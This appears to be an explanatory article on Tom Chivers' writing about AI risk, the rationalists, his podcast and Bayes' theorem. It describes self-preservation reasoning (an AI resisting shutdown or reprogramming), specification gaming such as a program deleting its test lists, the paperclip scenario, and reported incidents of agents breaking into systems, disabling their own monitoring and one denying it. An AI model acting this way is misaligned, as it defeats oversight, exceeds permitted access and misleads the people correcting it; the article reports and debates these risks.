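# Tom Chivers' Substack writing on AI, risk and rationalism

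## Who Tom Chivers is and where the newsletter fits

Tom Chivers is a British science writer who explains statistics, scientific controversies and the possible dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) to general readers. He is the lead writer of Flagship, a daily briefing from the news company Semafor, and the author of three books. The first is about AI and the people who worried about it early, the second about numbers in the news, and the third about Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis when new evidence arrives. He also hosts a podcast with the psychologist Stuart Ritchie, which they publish through Substack, a platform that lets writers and podcasters send their work straight to subscribers.

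Chivers' writing on AI is mostly about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The rationalists, a community devoted to better reasoning that grew up around the website LessWrong and the blog Slate Star Codex, did the most to interest him in it. His views on both subjects are known from his books, interviews and journalism. The Substack he shares with Ritchie deals mainly with other sciences, and there is very little evidence of a separate personal newsletter.

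### Career

According to The Transmitter's *Tom Chivers*, a short biography that predates his first book, Chivers grew up in Oxford and took a first-class degree in philosophy at Liverpool, then a master's at the Centre of Medical Law and Ethics at King's College London. So he learned his science as a reporter.

He joined the Daily Telegraph in 2007 and wrote comment and features there for seven years. From 2015 to 2018 he was a science writer at BuzzFeed UK. He then went freelance and became science editor of UnHerd, a British online magazine. In February 2022 he moved to The i Paper, a daily newspaper (Ahmed, *Chivers joins The i Paper as science writer*, 2022), and by April 2023 he was at Semafor. UnHerd published an article of his on statistics in criminal trials in 2024, after he had left its staff.

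The Royal Statistical Society gave Chivers its award for statistical excellence in journalism in 2018 and 2020, and the Association of British Science Writers named him its science journalist of the year in 2021. The novelist Terry Pratchett once called him "far too nice to be a journalist", according to Chivers' website.

### The three books

*The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019) describes the rationalists and sets out the case that a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at nearly all mental work, could be catastrophic. *How to Read Numbers* (2021), which he wrote with his cousin David Chivers, explains how statistics in the news mislead, with examples from Covid-19, health care, politics and crime. *Everything Is Predictable* (2024) is about how Bayes' theorem, in the words of the subtitle, "explains the world".

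Sources differ on how many books Chivers has written. His literary agency, Janklow & Nesbit UK, credits him with four in *Tom Chivers* because it lists *The AI Does Not Hate You* and *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2021) separately. These are the same book, and *Tom Chivers* gives the earlier title as the original name of the later. Ahmed, writing in February 2022, when both titles were in print, counted two books in all, this one and *How to Read Numbers*.

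Before either of these titles, while Chivers was still working on the book, it was called *The Rationalists: Artificial intelligence and the geeks who want to save the world*. The main title changed from the community to AI in 2019, then back to the community for the reissue. Both versions reflect the contents, since the book is partly an argument about AI and partly a portrait of the people who make that argument.

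### The rationalists, and how Chivers met them

The index *Publications* quotes a line from the blog Astral Codex Ten that defines the rationalist community as a group "mostly centered around" the discussion site LessWrong. The blog is the community's other main gathering place. A psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area who writes as Scott Alexander started it in 2013 as Slate Star Codex, took it down in June 2020, and relaunched it on Substack as Astral Codex Ten in January 2021. Its subjects include medicine, psychiatry, philosophy and the future.

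The group shares an interest in how to think well, and in particular how to hold beliefs with the right degree of confidence. Many of its members applied that interest to AI years before the subject was respectable, and many concluded that the danger was serious, though they disagree about how serious. When Ian Leslie interviewed Chivers for *FLASHPOINTS #10* (2023), Chivers placed Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the community's best-known writers, among the despairing and described Alexander as noticeably less pessimistic.

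It is unclear how Chivers first came across these people. In July 2021, Alexander described him as a "reader and commenter" on the blog, which suggests he was a participant as well as a reporter. But that was two years after the book came out, so it doesn't show whether reading the blog led to the book or the other way round.

Alexander's remark came with a story about being interviewed for the book, which survives in *Tom Chivers*, an index of the writer's appearances on the blog. Chivers had asked to talk informally with Alexander and his girlfriend at the time. She was trying to decide whether she was ready to have children, so she had got one of the robot babies that schools use to teach pupils how demanding an infant is. If she left it alone, it would cry and mark her down as unfit, so the couple had it with them at the interview. Chivers noticed it, and they had to persuade him that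 they were normal people and that the robot baby had nothing to do with their belonging to a group they wanted to show was "NOT a robot cult".

Alexander thought Chivers had been "very gracious" in not dwelling much on the scene in the book. This is the interviewee's version, and a comic one, but it gives some idea of how Chivers worked, because the scene would have suited a mocking article about strange people in California very well.

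The good relations lasted. In August 2023 Alexander called Chivers and Ritchie "friends of the blog" and jokingly recommended their new podcast "on priors", using the rationalists' term for the probabilities given to hypotheses before the evidence is in. He doesn't listen to podcasts and had not heard an episode. Chivers therefore writes about the rationalists as someone they like and trust. That probably got him better access than a hostile reporter would have had, but it is also a reason to check his account against those of less friendly writers.

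### The podcast and its Substack

Chivers and Ritchie have published their podcast since 24 July 2023, at first as The Studies Show, a weekly programme about scientific controversies. In September 2025 they renamed it Science Fictions, after Ritchie's book about what goes wrong in research. Chivers wrote the post announcing the change.

That month, the front page of Chivers and Ritchie's *The Science Fictions Podcast* listed numbered episodes, which had reached 85, and a separate series for paying subscribers, which had reached at least 22. Recent subjects included the decline of insects, brain training, dark matter, diversity training and the companies that manufacture fake scientific papers. Most entries are recordings with notes, although Chivers sometimes posts under his own name alone.

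AI hardly features in the podcast *Science Fictions*, judging by the episode descriptions in MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Science Fictions*. Fourteen episodes from between April and September 2024 cover alcohol, addiction, peanut allergy, vitamin D, loneliness, the effects of lead on crime and on intelligence, forensic science, and whether depression is a single thing. None is about AI, so subscribers in those months were paying for episodes on other subjects. The full list has 139 episodes, however, and the pair may have discussed AI in some of the others.

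The podcast uses the same method as Chivers's writing on AI. The hosts typically start with a familiar claim, such as that the brain finishes maturing at 25 or that loneliness is as bad as fifteen cigarettes a day, and go back to the studies to see how well they support it. Listeners from the rationalist community have recommended the programme for this reason, and one noted that Chivers "keeps mentioning Bayes and Scott Alexander".

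Ritchie was a lecturer at King's College London and now works at Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. His employer would matter in an episode on AI risk, though it matters little in one on peanut allergy. It is also relevant because Chivers regularly writes news items about Anthropic in his job at Semafor.

### Is there a personal newsletter?

Chivers may also have a Substack that he writes alone, possibly titled *Nonsense on Stilts*. Its start date and frequency are unconfirmed, and no posts from it have been found.

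Chivers does not advertise a personal newsletter in the places where one would expect it. In May 2025 his Bluesky profile pointed readers to Flagship, *Everything Is Predictable* and the podcast. His website mentions no newsletter of his own. Perhaps the strongest evidence is the podcast's front page, which in September 2025 linked to Ritchie's personal Substack but not to one by Chivers. He may have started a newsletter and let it lapse, or may write one occasionally without promoting it, but a personal newsletter is unlikely to have been one of his main outlets in 2025.

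Alexander's *Links For December 2022* (2022), a monthly collection of things worth reading, includes the entry "Tom Chivers on 'the dress' optical illusion". The dress was in a photograph, and some people saw it as blue and black while others saw it as white and gold. The entry could have linked to a post in Chivers' newsletter, but it more likely pointed to a tweet. Alexander ended the line with a colon, as he did elsewhere in the collection before a picture or a tweet, and a reader puzzling over the entry referred to "the Twitter picture".

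### What each format allows

Chivers told Leslie that existential risk from AI is a "crazy-sounding topic that's very hard to convey in an 800-word newspaper column". He thought the press did cover the subject, but that much of the coverage was of the "lol tech bros" type. Some people dismiss the idea because it sounds like the film *Terminator*, and others suspect technology companies of using it to distract from the harm they already do. A columnist has to address both reactions before starting on the argument, which leaves little room for it in 800 words.

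His work at Semafor is shorter still. In June 2026, Semafor's *Tom Chivers* page had eighteen items, each with a headline and a sentence of summary. They ranged from central banks to David Hockney's painting technique and the opening match of the World Cup. Four touched on AI: a price war between AI companies, a bank's decision to restrict Anthropic in Hong Kong, a French spy agency's break with the software company Palantir, and Anthropic's talks with the White House after the US government barred foreigners from its most advanced models. These items summarize the news and leave Chivers little room to say whether he thinks AI will turn out well.

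A Substack has no fixed length and no commissioning editor, so Chivers and Ritchie can follow tangents at length on their podcast. In May 2024 they set out to make an episode on whether lead in petrol causes crime, but got distracted and first made a whole episode about lead and intelligence. The following month they spent an hour on the meaning of addiction. According to MyPodcastData, that episode was in effect a long clarification of a throwaway remark in an earlier one. A newspaper would normally correct such a remark in one line or leave it uncorrected.

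The other difference is how much evidence the reader sees. For the episode on lead and intelligence, the notes link to an influential analysis from 2005, then to four critiques of it and a correction, the last of them from 2020. A listener who distrusts the hosts can follow the whole dispute. The June 2024 episode on forensic science can be compared almost directly with a magazine article, because Chivers had written about the dangers of "trial by statistics" for UnHerd that same year. His article is one of seventeen entries in the episode notes. The others include a Royal Statistical Society report on the same problem, a White House report on the weaknesses of forensic science, and a study based on interviews with 150 forensic examiners.

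A personal newsletter would presumably give him the same freedoms without a co-host, and would let him return to an argument as the facts changed. That would be particularly useful for AI, which changes too quickly for a book to keep up easily. His first book, since retitled, came out in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT made large language models (AI systems trained to predict text) familiar to the public.

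In *The AI Does Not Hate You*, Chivers had room to introduce the people and take the argument one step at a time, which he says a column cannot do. Long interviews come closest to that among his later work. Leslie normally interviewed academics and practitioners for the series, but made an exception for Chivers, its first journalist, on the grounds that he had written a book on the subject and was "very sane and not nutty". Leslie raised the obvious objections one after another, starting with why a machine would want to destroy anybody, and Chivers had the space to answer them.

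## Chivers' argument that AI could be catastrophic, and the objections to it

Chivers has made his case about AI on Substack at least once, in *The AI apocalypse debate* (2023), an early episode of the podcast The Studies Show. Ritchie plays a sceptic and questions him on whether AI could drive humanity extinct. The episode notes link to Chivers' first book and Katja Grace's survey of AI researchers. They also link to people who disagree with him, including the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who explains why he isn't worried, and the editors of Nature, who called worrying about doomsday a distraction.

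Chivers set out the argument in *Maybe the Rationalists are right*, a 2019 essay in The Irish Times written to accompany the book. He repeated it in his interview with Leslie in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. The two versions share most of their reasoning and several examples.

### Competence without malice

When Chivers told people in 2019 that he was writing about dangerous AI, they tended to say "Like the Terminator". He thought Disney's *Fantasia* was a better comparison. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to do his work, and the broom causes trouble by doing exactly that. Similarly, an AI could cause a disaster while following its programming, because the goal people write down leaves out most of what they care about.

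His evidence is a 2018 paper on programs that researchers had evolved by making many versions compete and breeding from the most successful. One program had to win at noughts and crosses on a huge board. It played moves billions of squares away, and its opponents ran out of memory trying to model a board that size and crashed, so it won by default. Another had to sort lists, but it deleted the lists it would be checked against and returned empty ones, which always counted as correct. A third had to travel from one point to another. Instead of growing legs, it grew into a tall tower and fell over in the right direction. The programmers had scored each program on a stand-in for what they wanted, and the winners scored well without doing what the programmers wanted.

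People also pursue targets at the expense of their purpose. Chivers told Leslie about schools that the government rewards for the number of pupils who get at least a C in their exams at 16. Teachers then concentrate on the pupils on the border between C and D and neglect the rest. They do this even though they know what the target is for and went into teaching because they care about it, whereas a machine might not care about it at all.

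The usual response is that a very clever AI would realise that nobody wanted this. Chivers replies that it might well, but that it "doesn't care what you want". He draws an analogy with evolution, which "wants" people to pass on their genes and gave them a liking for sex and sweet food to get them to do so, but people pursue both for their own sake.

The next step is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give an agent the same subgoals. The 2019 essay gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to win chess games. It will win more games if nobody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to stop anyone from reprogramming it to care about Monopoly, and to acquire more computing power for thinking about chess. Almost any other goal would give it the same reasons, so designers can't make an AI safe just by choosing a goal that sounds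 harmless.

Chivers adds that this could happen quickly. An AI as clever as its makers could presumably improve its own design, and the improved version could do the same, a process that the mathematician I.J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought the jump from below human level to above it might take hours or days. This is the most speculative part of the argument, and the rest doesn't depend on it. If the jump took twenty years, the AI would have the same reasons to resist being switched off, but people would have far more time to notice and respond.

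Chivers has kept looking for everyday examples to explain the argument. He opened an UnHerd article in August 2020 with threadworms, the parasites that small children bring home from school, and promised that they would help readers see why AI was worth worrying about (Chivers, 2020).

### The paperclip example

Suppose a company tells a very capable AI to make as many paperclips as possible and scores it on the number it makes. At first the AI does what the company hoped, and runs the factory better. But the score has no upper limit, so more metal, energy and computing power always help. Switching the AI off would stop production, so preventing that would let it make more paperclips. People are a problem because they might interfere, and because they contain and use materials that could become paperclips. Killing them doesn't lower the score, which counts only paperclips. In the version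 Chivers gave Leslie, the AI ends by turning "every single atom in the solar system" into paperclips.

An obvious fix is to ask for a million paperclips and no more. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom thought this could still go wrong, because the AI could never be quite certain it had reached the target and might keep using up resources to make sure.

Chivers argues that even a sensible goal can lead to catastrophe. His favourite example, which he used in both 2019 and 2023, is an AI asked to cure cancer. Hacking into nuclear missile systems is easier than solving the biochemistry, so the AI does that and kills everyone, which reduces the number of cancer cells to zero.

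Chivers is explaining other people's ideas, and he credits them. The title *The AI Does Not Hate You* comes from a line of Yudkowsky's, which goes on to say that "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The paperclips are generally credited to Bostrom, for example in The Conversation's *AI is an existential threat just not the way you think*. Steven Poole, who reviewed Chivers' book for the Spectator, credited Bostrom's 2014 book with popularising the modern version of the problem. In a Spectator conversation with Phillips, Yudkowsky gave a less whimsical example of unintended harm, in which machines build so many fusion power plants that the waste heat boils the oceans and everyone dies.

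Before he became a pessimist about AI, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build safe advanced AI, because of the enormous good it could do, according to the history *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. He and Bostrom worked at a time when researchers tended to model an AI as a rational agent that maximises expected value, so the paperclip machine tries to maximise a single score without limit. How well that model fits the AI systems that companies later built is open to question.

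### How confident Chivers is

In 2019 Chivers wrote of AI catastrophe, "It does sound sci-fi. I realise that, and maybe it is." He cited surveys in which AI researchers put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 15–20 per cent on average. If those estimates were ten times too high, he reasoned, the chance would still be 1 or 2 per cent in his children's lifetime. He put the chance of their dying in a road accident at about 0.5 per cent, and he spent "an awful lot of time" worrying about that.

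This is an argument for paying attention, and 1 or 2 per cent is not quite Chivers' own estimate. The argument assumes the researchers are wrong by no more than a factor of ten, which the surveys can't show. A listener made this point about the episode in the comments on The Studies Show's Substack, and doubted that anyone answering by intuition could tell a small risk from one a hundred times smaller.

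By April 2023 Chivers was citing a lower range for the researchers, 5 to 15 per cent, and was more careful about what it meant. He called the figures "a bit murky", because some respondents might have included bad outcomes short of extinction. He also said many people he took seriously saw a realistic chance of disaster, at the level of "rolling double-ones" (1 in 36, or 2.8 per cent) or higher. That is slightly above his figure from 2019, but he again attributed it to other people.

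Chivers had clearly changed his mind about how soon it might happen. The essay cited a median forecast that superintelligent AI was 90 per cent likely by 2075. In 2023 he said that since ChatGPT came out, researchers had been talking about 20 or 30 years, but he warned that even experts are often badly wrong about such things. He recalled the computer scientist John McCarthy's prediction that machines would match humans in between 5 and 500 years, and said that "these days it feels closer to 5 than 500".

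He was also willing to rank AI above climate change as an existential threat. On his reading of the science, climate change will make the world much worse than it would otherwise be, but the typical person in 2100 will still be better off than the typical person in 2000. He didn't expect even a nuclear war to kill everyone, but he thought an AI might, because it could hunt down the survivors.

It is unclear whether he has become more worried since then. He covered the subject for Semafor in September 2026, but only in news reports. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon said the company believed it was the only responsible AI lab and was therefore racing to build superintelligence first. A day later, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported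 that other prominent researchers had backed Coxon. One was Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, later a founder of Anthropic. Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

These are Coxon's and Christiano's opinions, not necessarily Chivers'. But the reports do show how much news coverage of the subject had changed since 2023, when Chivers complained that the press mostly treated it as a joke about technology people. By 2026 it was an ordinary item in a morning news briefing.

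### Language models, and the objection that they only imitate text

Chivers has said more about what language models imply about when superintelligence might arrive than about how they work. In 2023 he passed on a rumour that people at OpenAI expected GPT-5 to "achieve generality", and added that people always get over-excited about their own work. He doesn't seem to have taken a public position on whether the models understand what they write, but he told Leslie that there is "no ghost in the machine" that could step back from the programming and decide to care about something else.

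Many critics thought that language models were the wrong kind of thing to fear. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued that a language model learns only which words tend to go together and has no access to what the words are about. Its output seems meaningful because readers are used to there being a mind behind a text and supply the meaning themselves. If this is right, a language model has no goals and no picture of the world, so Chivers' argument doesn't apply to it.

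*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) gives a more careful version. It argues that a bare model can only predict which words are likely to follow a given text, even after further training with human feedback. People should therefore distinguish the model from the assistant that a company builds around it.

Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, examined the claim that models only parrot patterns as one of three recurring criticisms, and called for more nuance in the debate. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* goes further and sets out to refute that claim, along with the related claims that a system needs senses to understand the world and that the models merely memorise. The parrot argument is weak where it infers what a system learned from how it was trained. A model that has to predict the next move in the record of a chess game will do better if it keeps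 track of the board. Chivers' comparison with evolution would also support this point, although he used it for another purpose. Evolution selected only for reproduction, and it produced creatures that can do physics.

His examples also suggest a different answer, that understanding may not matter much. The program that won at noughts and crosses by crashing its opponents presumably understood nothing, but it found a way to win that its makers had not intended, which is all the argument requires. The parrot objection was reasonable in 2021, when models did little but produce text, but it is much weaker against systems that can run programs and work for hours towards a result.

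### The objection that talk of extinction is a distraction

After Coxon's resignation, several writers on the left argued that the warnings help the companies. Richard Seymour puts this most strongly in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), arguing that an executive who says the product might end humanity is also saying that it is the most important product in the world and that society should put a huge share of its resources into it. The warnings have not hurt the companies' business. Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, similarly called extinction a story that the AI industry itself had imposed.

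In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, Lennard (2026) argued that people who present AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption are asking the public to ignore the data centres and military uses of AI that already exist, while technology executives get extremely rich.

Chivers had answered an earlier form of this argument in 2023. He agreed that biased algorithms were a real problem, though he thought critics should ask what they were comparing them with, since a racist algorithm is easier to correct than a racist person. He also said these problems didn't make it "inherently insane or a distraction" to talk about catastrophe as well. His logic is hard to fault, but it doesn't quite answer Lennard's point that newspapers and legislators have limited attention and executives have a lot of influence over where it goes.

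The history is a better reply to Seymour and Ball. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965 and Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000, long before companies were selling chatbots. So the industry did not invent the fear, although the fear may have been useful to it. Coxon's case is awkward for both sides. Coxon was resigning in protest, not making a sales pitch, but the complaint was that Anthropic's belief in its own responsibility had become a reason to go faster, which is close to what the critics suspect.

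A person can also worry about both kinds of harm at once. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* argues that AI threatens many sorts of catastrophe, whether or not extinction is one of them, and questions why private companies should have so much power over the future. Someone who accepts this can support stricter control of the companies without deciding between Chivers and Lennard.

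A listener to the podcast made a more practical objection about vested interests. The listener thought Chivers and Ritchie had been "extremely credulous" about forecasts from an industry that had promised self-driving lorries would have put truckers out of work by then, which hadn't happened. That was a good reason for doubt in 2023, but it is a weaker one now that the forecasts can be compared with measurements.

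### The objection that the fear is misplaced

The day after Chivers' second report, his colleague Reed Albergotti (2026), Semafor's technology editor, published *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, which took the opposite view from the researchers. A week later another colleague, J.D. Capelouto (2026), searched newspaper archives and found that people had once argued about nuclear power and its regulation in much the same way, though his article, *Fears about technology causing extinction are not unprecedented*, said the analogy had limits.

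The nuclear comparison can support either side. The world didn't end, but governments regulated nuclear technology very heavily, so the world's survival is poor evidence that the fear was unnecessary. Chivers had used the same history in 2023 to make the opposite point. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and by the next day, as Chivers tells it, Leo Szilárd had worked out how to produce it.

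The fullest argument that the fear is misplaced came from another of the podcast's listeners, who compared the AI argument to Thomas Malthus's. In 1798 Malthus reasoned that population grows faster than the food supply, so disaster was inevitable. The logic looked sound, but he hadn't allowed for human ingenuity. The listener thought people worried about AI were making the same mistake, because AI systems enter a world full of regulators, safeguards and people who adapt. The listener also proposed a test. Climate scientists won over the sceptics because the harm grew gradually with the warming. Likewise, if superintelligent AI would be catastrophic, AI that is not quite superintelligent should already be doing some damage, and in October 2023 the listener could see none.

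Chivers' general answer is that a small chance of an enormous loss deserves attention. He pointed out to Leslie that even Gary Marcus, a researcher well known for doubting AI's progress, thought a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe was worth taking seriously. A third listener thought this sounded like Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the stakes are infinite, however poor the evidence. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Pascal's reasoning works for any probability above zero and Chivers was talking about odds that people insure against. But if the true chance is one in a million, most of his case fails, so it matters a good deal whether the kind of evidence the second listener asked for exists.

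### The evidence from 2026

There is now some evidence that very capable AI systems are coming, and sooner than Chivers' sources expected in 2019. The evaluation group METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software, and models still fail half the time on tasks at their horizon. The results also don't show what very capable systems will try to do.

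The incidents OpenAI has disclosed bear more directly on that. By mid-October 2026 the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June an agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, Platformer's *Congress proposes an AI kill switch* described lawmakers' interest in an attack by an OpenAI agent on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covered two further cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of those agents then falsely denied doing so.

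OpenAI said that the agents in those two cases might only have been too persistent, and that it had no satisfying explanation. Excessive persistence would not reassure Chivers, because it is roughly what he predicted, a system that treats a safeguard as an obstacle to finishing its task. The cases are also examples of the smaller harms that the listener wanted to see first, but they show little beyond that. OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and 19 is a tiny number compared with all the work its agents do. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, although he also called it "completely unacceptable". Nobody has shown that these agents were pursuing a lasting goal of their own, as the paperclip machine does.

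METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is probably the best guide to how much danger there was. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their makers' intentions was low. In October, METR's best guess was that this was true, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. It found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR's conclusion is reassuring about July 2026 but becomes less so as models improve, and by METR's own measure the models' time horizon doubled again before the end of November.

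## Bayesian reasoning, forecasting and the rationalists

How much people should worry about incidents like OpenAI's depends partly on what they believed beforehand and on how far the new evidence should change their view. Rationalists use Bayes' theorem, the subject of Chivers' third book, to work this out.

### Bayes' theorem

"The usual way to explain Bayes' theorem is with medical testing," Chivers writes, in a line that Kirkus Reviews quotes in its review of *Everything Is Predictable*. Suppose 100,000 people take a test for a disease that 1 per cent of them have. The test catches 90 per cent of the people who are ill and wrongly flags 9 per cent of the healthy. Of the 1,000 ill people, 900 test positive, but so do 8,910 of the 99,000 healthy people, which makes 9,810 positive results. Someone who tests positive therefore has a 900 in 9,810 chance of being ill, or about 9.2 per cent.

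The general formula is:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

H is the hypothesis (this person is ill) and E is the evidence (the test was positive). P(H) is the prior, which here is 0.01. P(E | H) is the probability of a positive test if the person is ill, 0.9. P(E) is the probability of a positive test for anyone, ill or not, 0.0981. P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability that the person is ill given the positive test.

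The prior matters a great deal. If 20 per cent of the 100,000 had the disease, a positive result on the same test would mean a 71 per cent chance of being ill. So Chivers' *Everything Is Predictable*, which explains the theorem with a Covid test, combines the result with how common the virus is among people like the patient.

The calculation is easier with odds. A prior of 5 per cent means odds of 1 to 19. If new evidence is twice as likely when the hypothesis is true as when it is false, the odds double to 2 to 19, which is a probability of 2 in 21, or about 9.5 per cent. Evidence that is equally likely either way leaves the odds unchanged. All these numbers are illustrations, not Chivers' estimates of the danger from AI or anything else.

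### Studies, courts and the dress

Chivers applies the theorem first to the way scientists report results. Many studies give a p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the study's if there were no real effect. Readers often mistake it for the probability that there is no real effect. The two differ in the same way that the chance that a healthy person tests positive differs from the chance that a person who tested positive is healthy.

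*Book review*, a post on the LessWrong mirror GreaterWrong about Chivers' book, points out that a p-value and a Bayesian comparison of hypotheses can even support opposite conclusions. If someone tosses a coin 10,000 times and gets 5,103 heads, the p-value is about 0.04, which by the usual convention counts as evidence that the coin is biased. But exactly 5,103 heads is nearly ten times more likely from a fair coin than from one whose bias could be anything, because such a coin could just as easily have produced 2,000 heads or 9,000. Someone comparing those two hypotheses should therefore become more confident that the coin is fair.

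Chivers connects this confusion to the replication crisis, the discovery that many published findings don't hold up when other scientists repeat the work. The reviewer agrees, and adds that journals prefer surprising results and can publish more of them by relying on p-values, so a scientist who switched to Bayesian methods when others didn't would be at a disadvantage. But the reviewer thinks Chivers overlooks that p-values can help a researcher judge whether an experiment was large enough.

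The same mistake can send people to prison. If one person in a million would match some forensic evidence by chance, about 60 people in a country of 60 million would match it, so a match alone doesn't make any one of them the probable culprit. The Royal Society notes in its description of the book *Everything Is Predictable* that courts have jailed innocent people by ignoring this kind of reasoning.

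In January 2021, Chivers wrote two UnHerd articles, listed on the site's page *Tom Chivers*, one on which Covid tests to trust and the other arguing that the country couldn't wait for perfect data. *Can you predict the future?*, an extract from the book's introduction, makes a similar point about decisions in general. Chivers writes that life is like poker, "where you're trying to make the best decisions using the limited information you have," rather than chess, where players can see the whole board.

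In the last part of the book, Chivers discusses predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly guesses what is out there and uses the senses to correct the guess. The Irish Times' review, *Everything Is Predictable* (2024), gives the example of booking a holiday, which involves predicting that the destination will still exist next summer.

The photograph of "the dress", which Chivers has commented on, is a good test case for Bayesian reasoning. As Science News' *The Dress divided the Internet, but it’s really about subtraction* explains, the brain tries to subtract the tint of the light falling on an object. The dress was royal blue and black, but in the photograph it came out light blue and brown. People whose brains assumed bluish daylight subtracted blue and saw white and gold. Those whose brains assumed warm indoor light subtracted orange-yellow and saw blue and black. The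 picture contains no skin and few other objects that would indicate the lighting, so the brain relies heavily on past experience. In Bayesian terms, people had different priors about the lighting and so interpreted the same evidence differently.

The reviewer on GreaterWrong found this part of the book well written and said that the mind's shortcuts closely approximate Bayes' theorem. The Royal Society went further in its description, saying that many people think the theorem is the underlying architecture of the brain.

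### Forecasting as a skill

Chivers thinks people predict the future all the time and can get better at it. Astronomers can predict the positions of the planets thousands of years ahead, and meteorologists can predict the weather a few days ahead. Most questions people care about fall in between.

The evidence that forecasting is a skill comes largely from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed fundamentally about how it was going, and wondered what the word "expert" could mean if so. Testing their expertise meant asking for numerical forecasts and scoring them. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Someone who gave an event an 80 per cent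 chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so a lower average is better.

Some people, known as superforecasters, have a measured record of consistently making unusually accurate predictions about world events. The Royal Society says they outperformed CIA analysts. Their approach is Bayesian, in that they start from how often similar things have happened and adjust as news comes in.

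### Can an unprecedented event have a probability?

Nothing like an AI catastrophe has ever happened, so a forecaster has no obvious place to start. Whether it makes sense to give one a probability depends on what a probability is. Frequentists define it as how often something happens over a long run of similar cases, so an event without similar cases doesn't have one. Bayesians use it to measure how much a person knows, so a person can have a probability for anything. Chivers spends a fair part of his book defending the Bayesian view.

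The case for giving a number is that it makes a belief testable, or at least easier to argue with. Two people can agree that there is a "realistic chance" of disaster when one means 1 in 3 and the other 1 in 1,000. Giving a number also forces people to say what would change their minds. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent and then reads that AI agents have weakened their own monitoring has to decide how much more likely such incidents are in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. If they are twice as likely, the figure should rise to about 9.5 per cent, and if they are equally likely in both, it should stay at 5. A government that refuses to put a number on the risk still has to decide how much to spend on reducing it, so it is relying on an unstated estimate.

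Critics reply that this is false precision. People can use the theorem to work out how far evidence should change a probability, but they have to choose the starting probability, or prior, themselves. Someone who starts at 0.01 per cent and accepts the same evidence ends at 0.02 per cent without making any error of reasoning. Doctors can settle an argument about the prior for a disease by counting patients, but there are no comparable cases to count for AI.

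Scoring forecasts doesn't help much either. If an AI catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to do it. Suppose instead that one forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2100, another gives 5 per cent, and no catastrophe happens. The first gave that outcome 99 per cent and the second 95 per cent, so by Bayes' theorem the result favours the first by a factor of only 1.04.

The essayist Nassim Taleb argues that forecasters can't put odds on the rare events that matter most. In *Everything Is Predictable*, an episode of the podcast The Curious Worldview, the host interviewed Chivers and warned "Talebian listeners" that Chivers' book contradicted their worldview.

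The critics are right that no one has the information to tell a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe from a 9.5 per cent one, and averaging survey answers doesn't provide it. But they have a weaker case for dropping the numbers, because a vague phrase rests on the same guesses and makes them harder to see. A sensible compromise is to treat the figures as rough orders of magnitude, and to test the people who give them on shorter-term questions whose answers can be checked.

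The Forecasting Research Institute did this with its 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions settled by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Their short-run scores therefore gave no reason to believe one group over the other where they disagreed about the long run.

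### What the forecasters got wrong about AI

Superforecasters have done badly on AI. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and they were only slightly off. Todd reckons that anyone who assumed that what these heads predicted in six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

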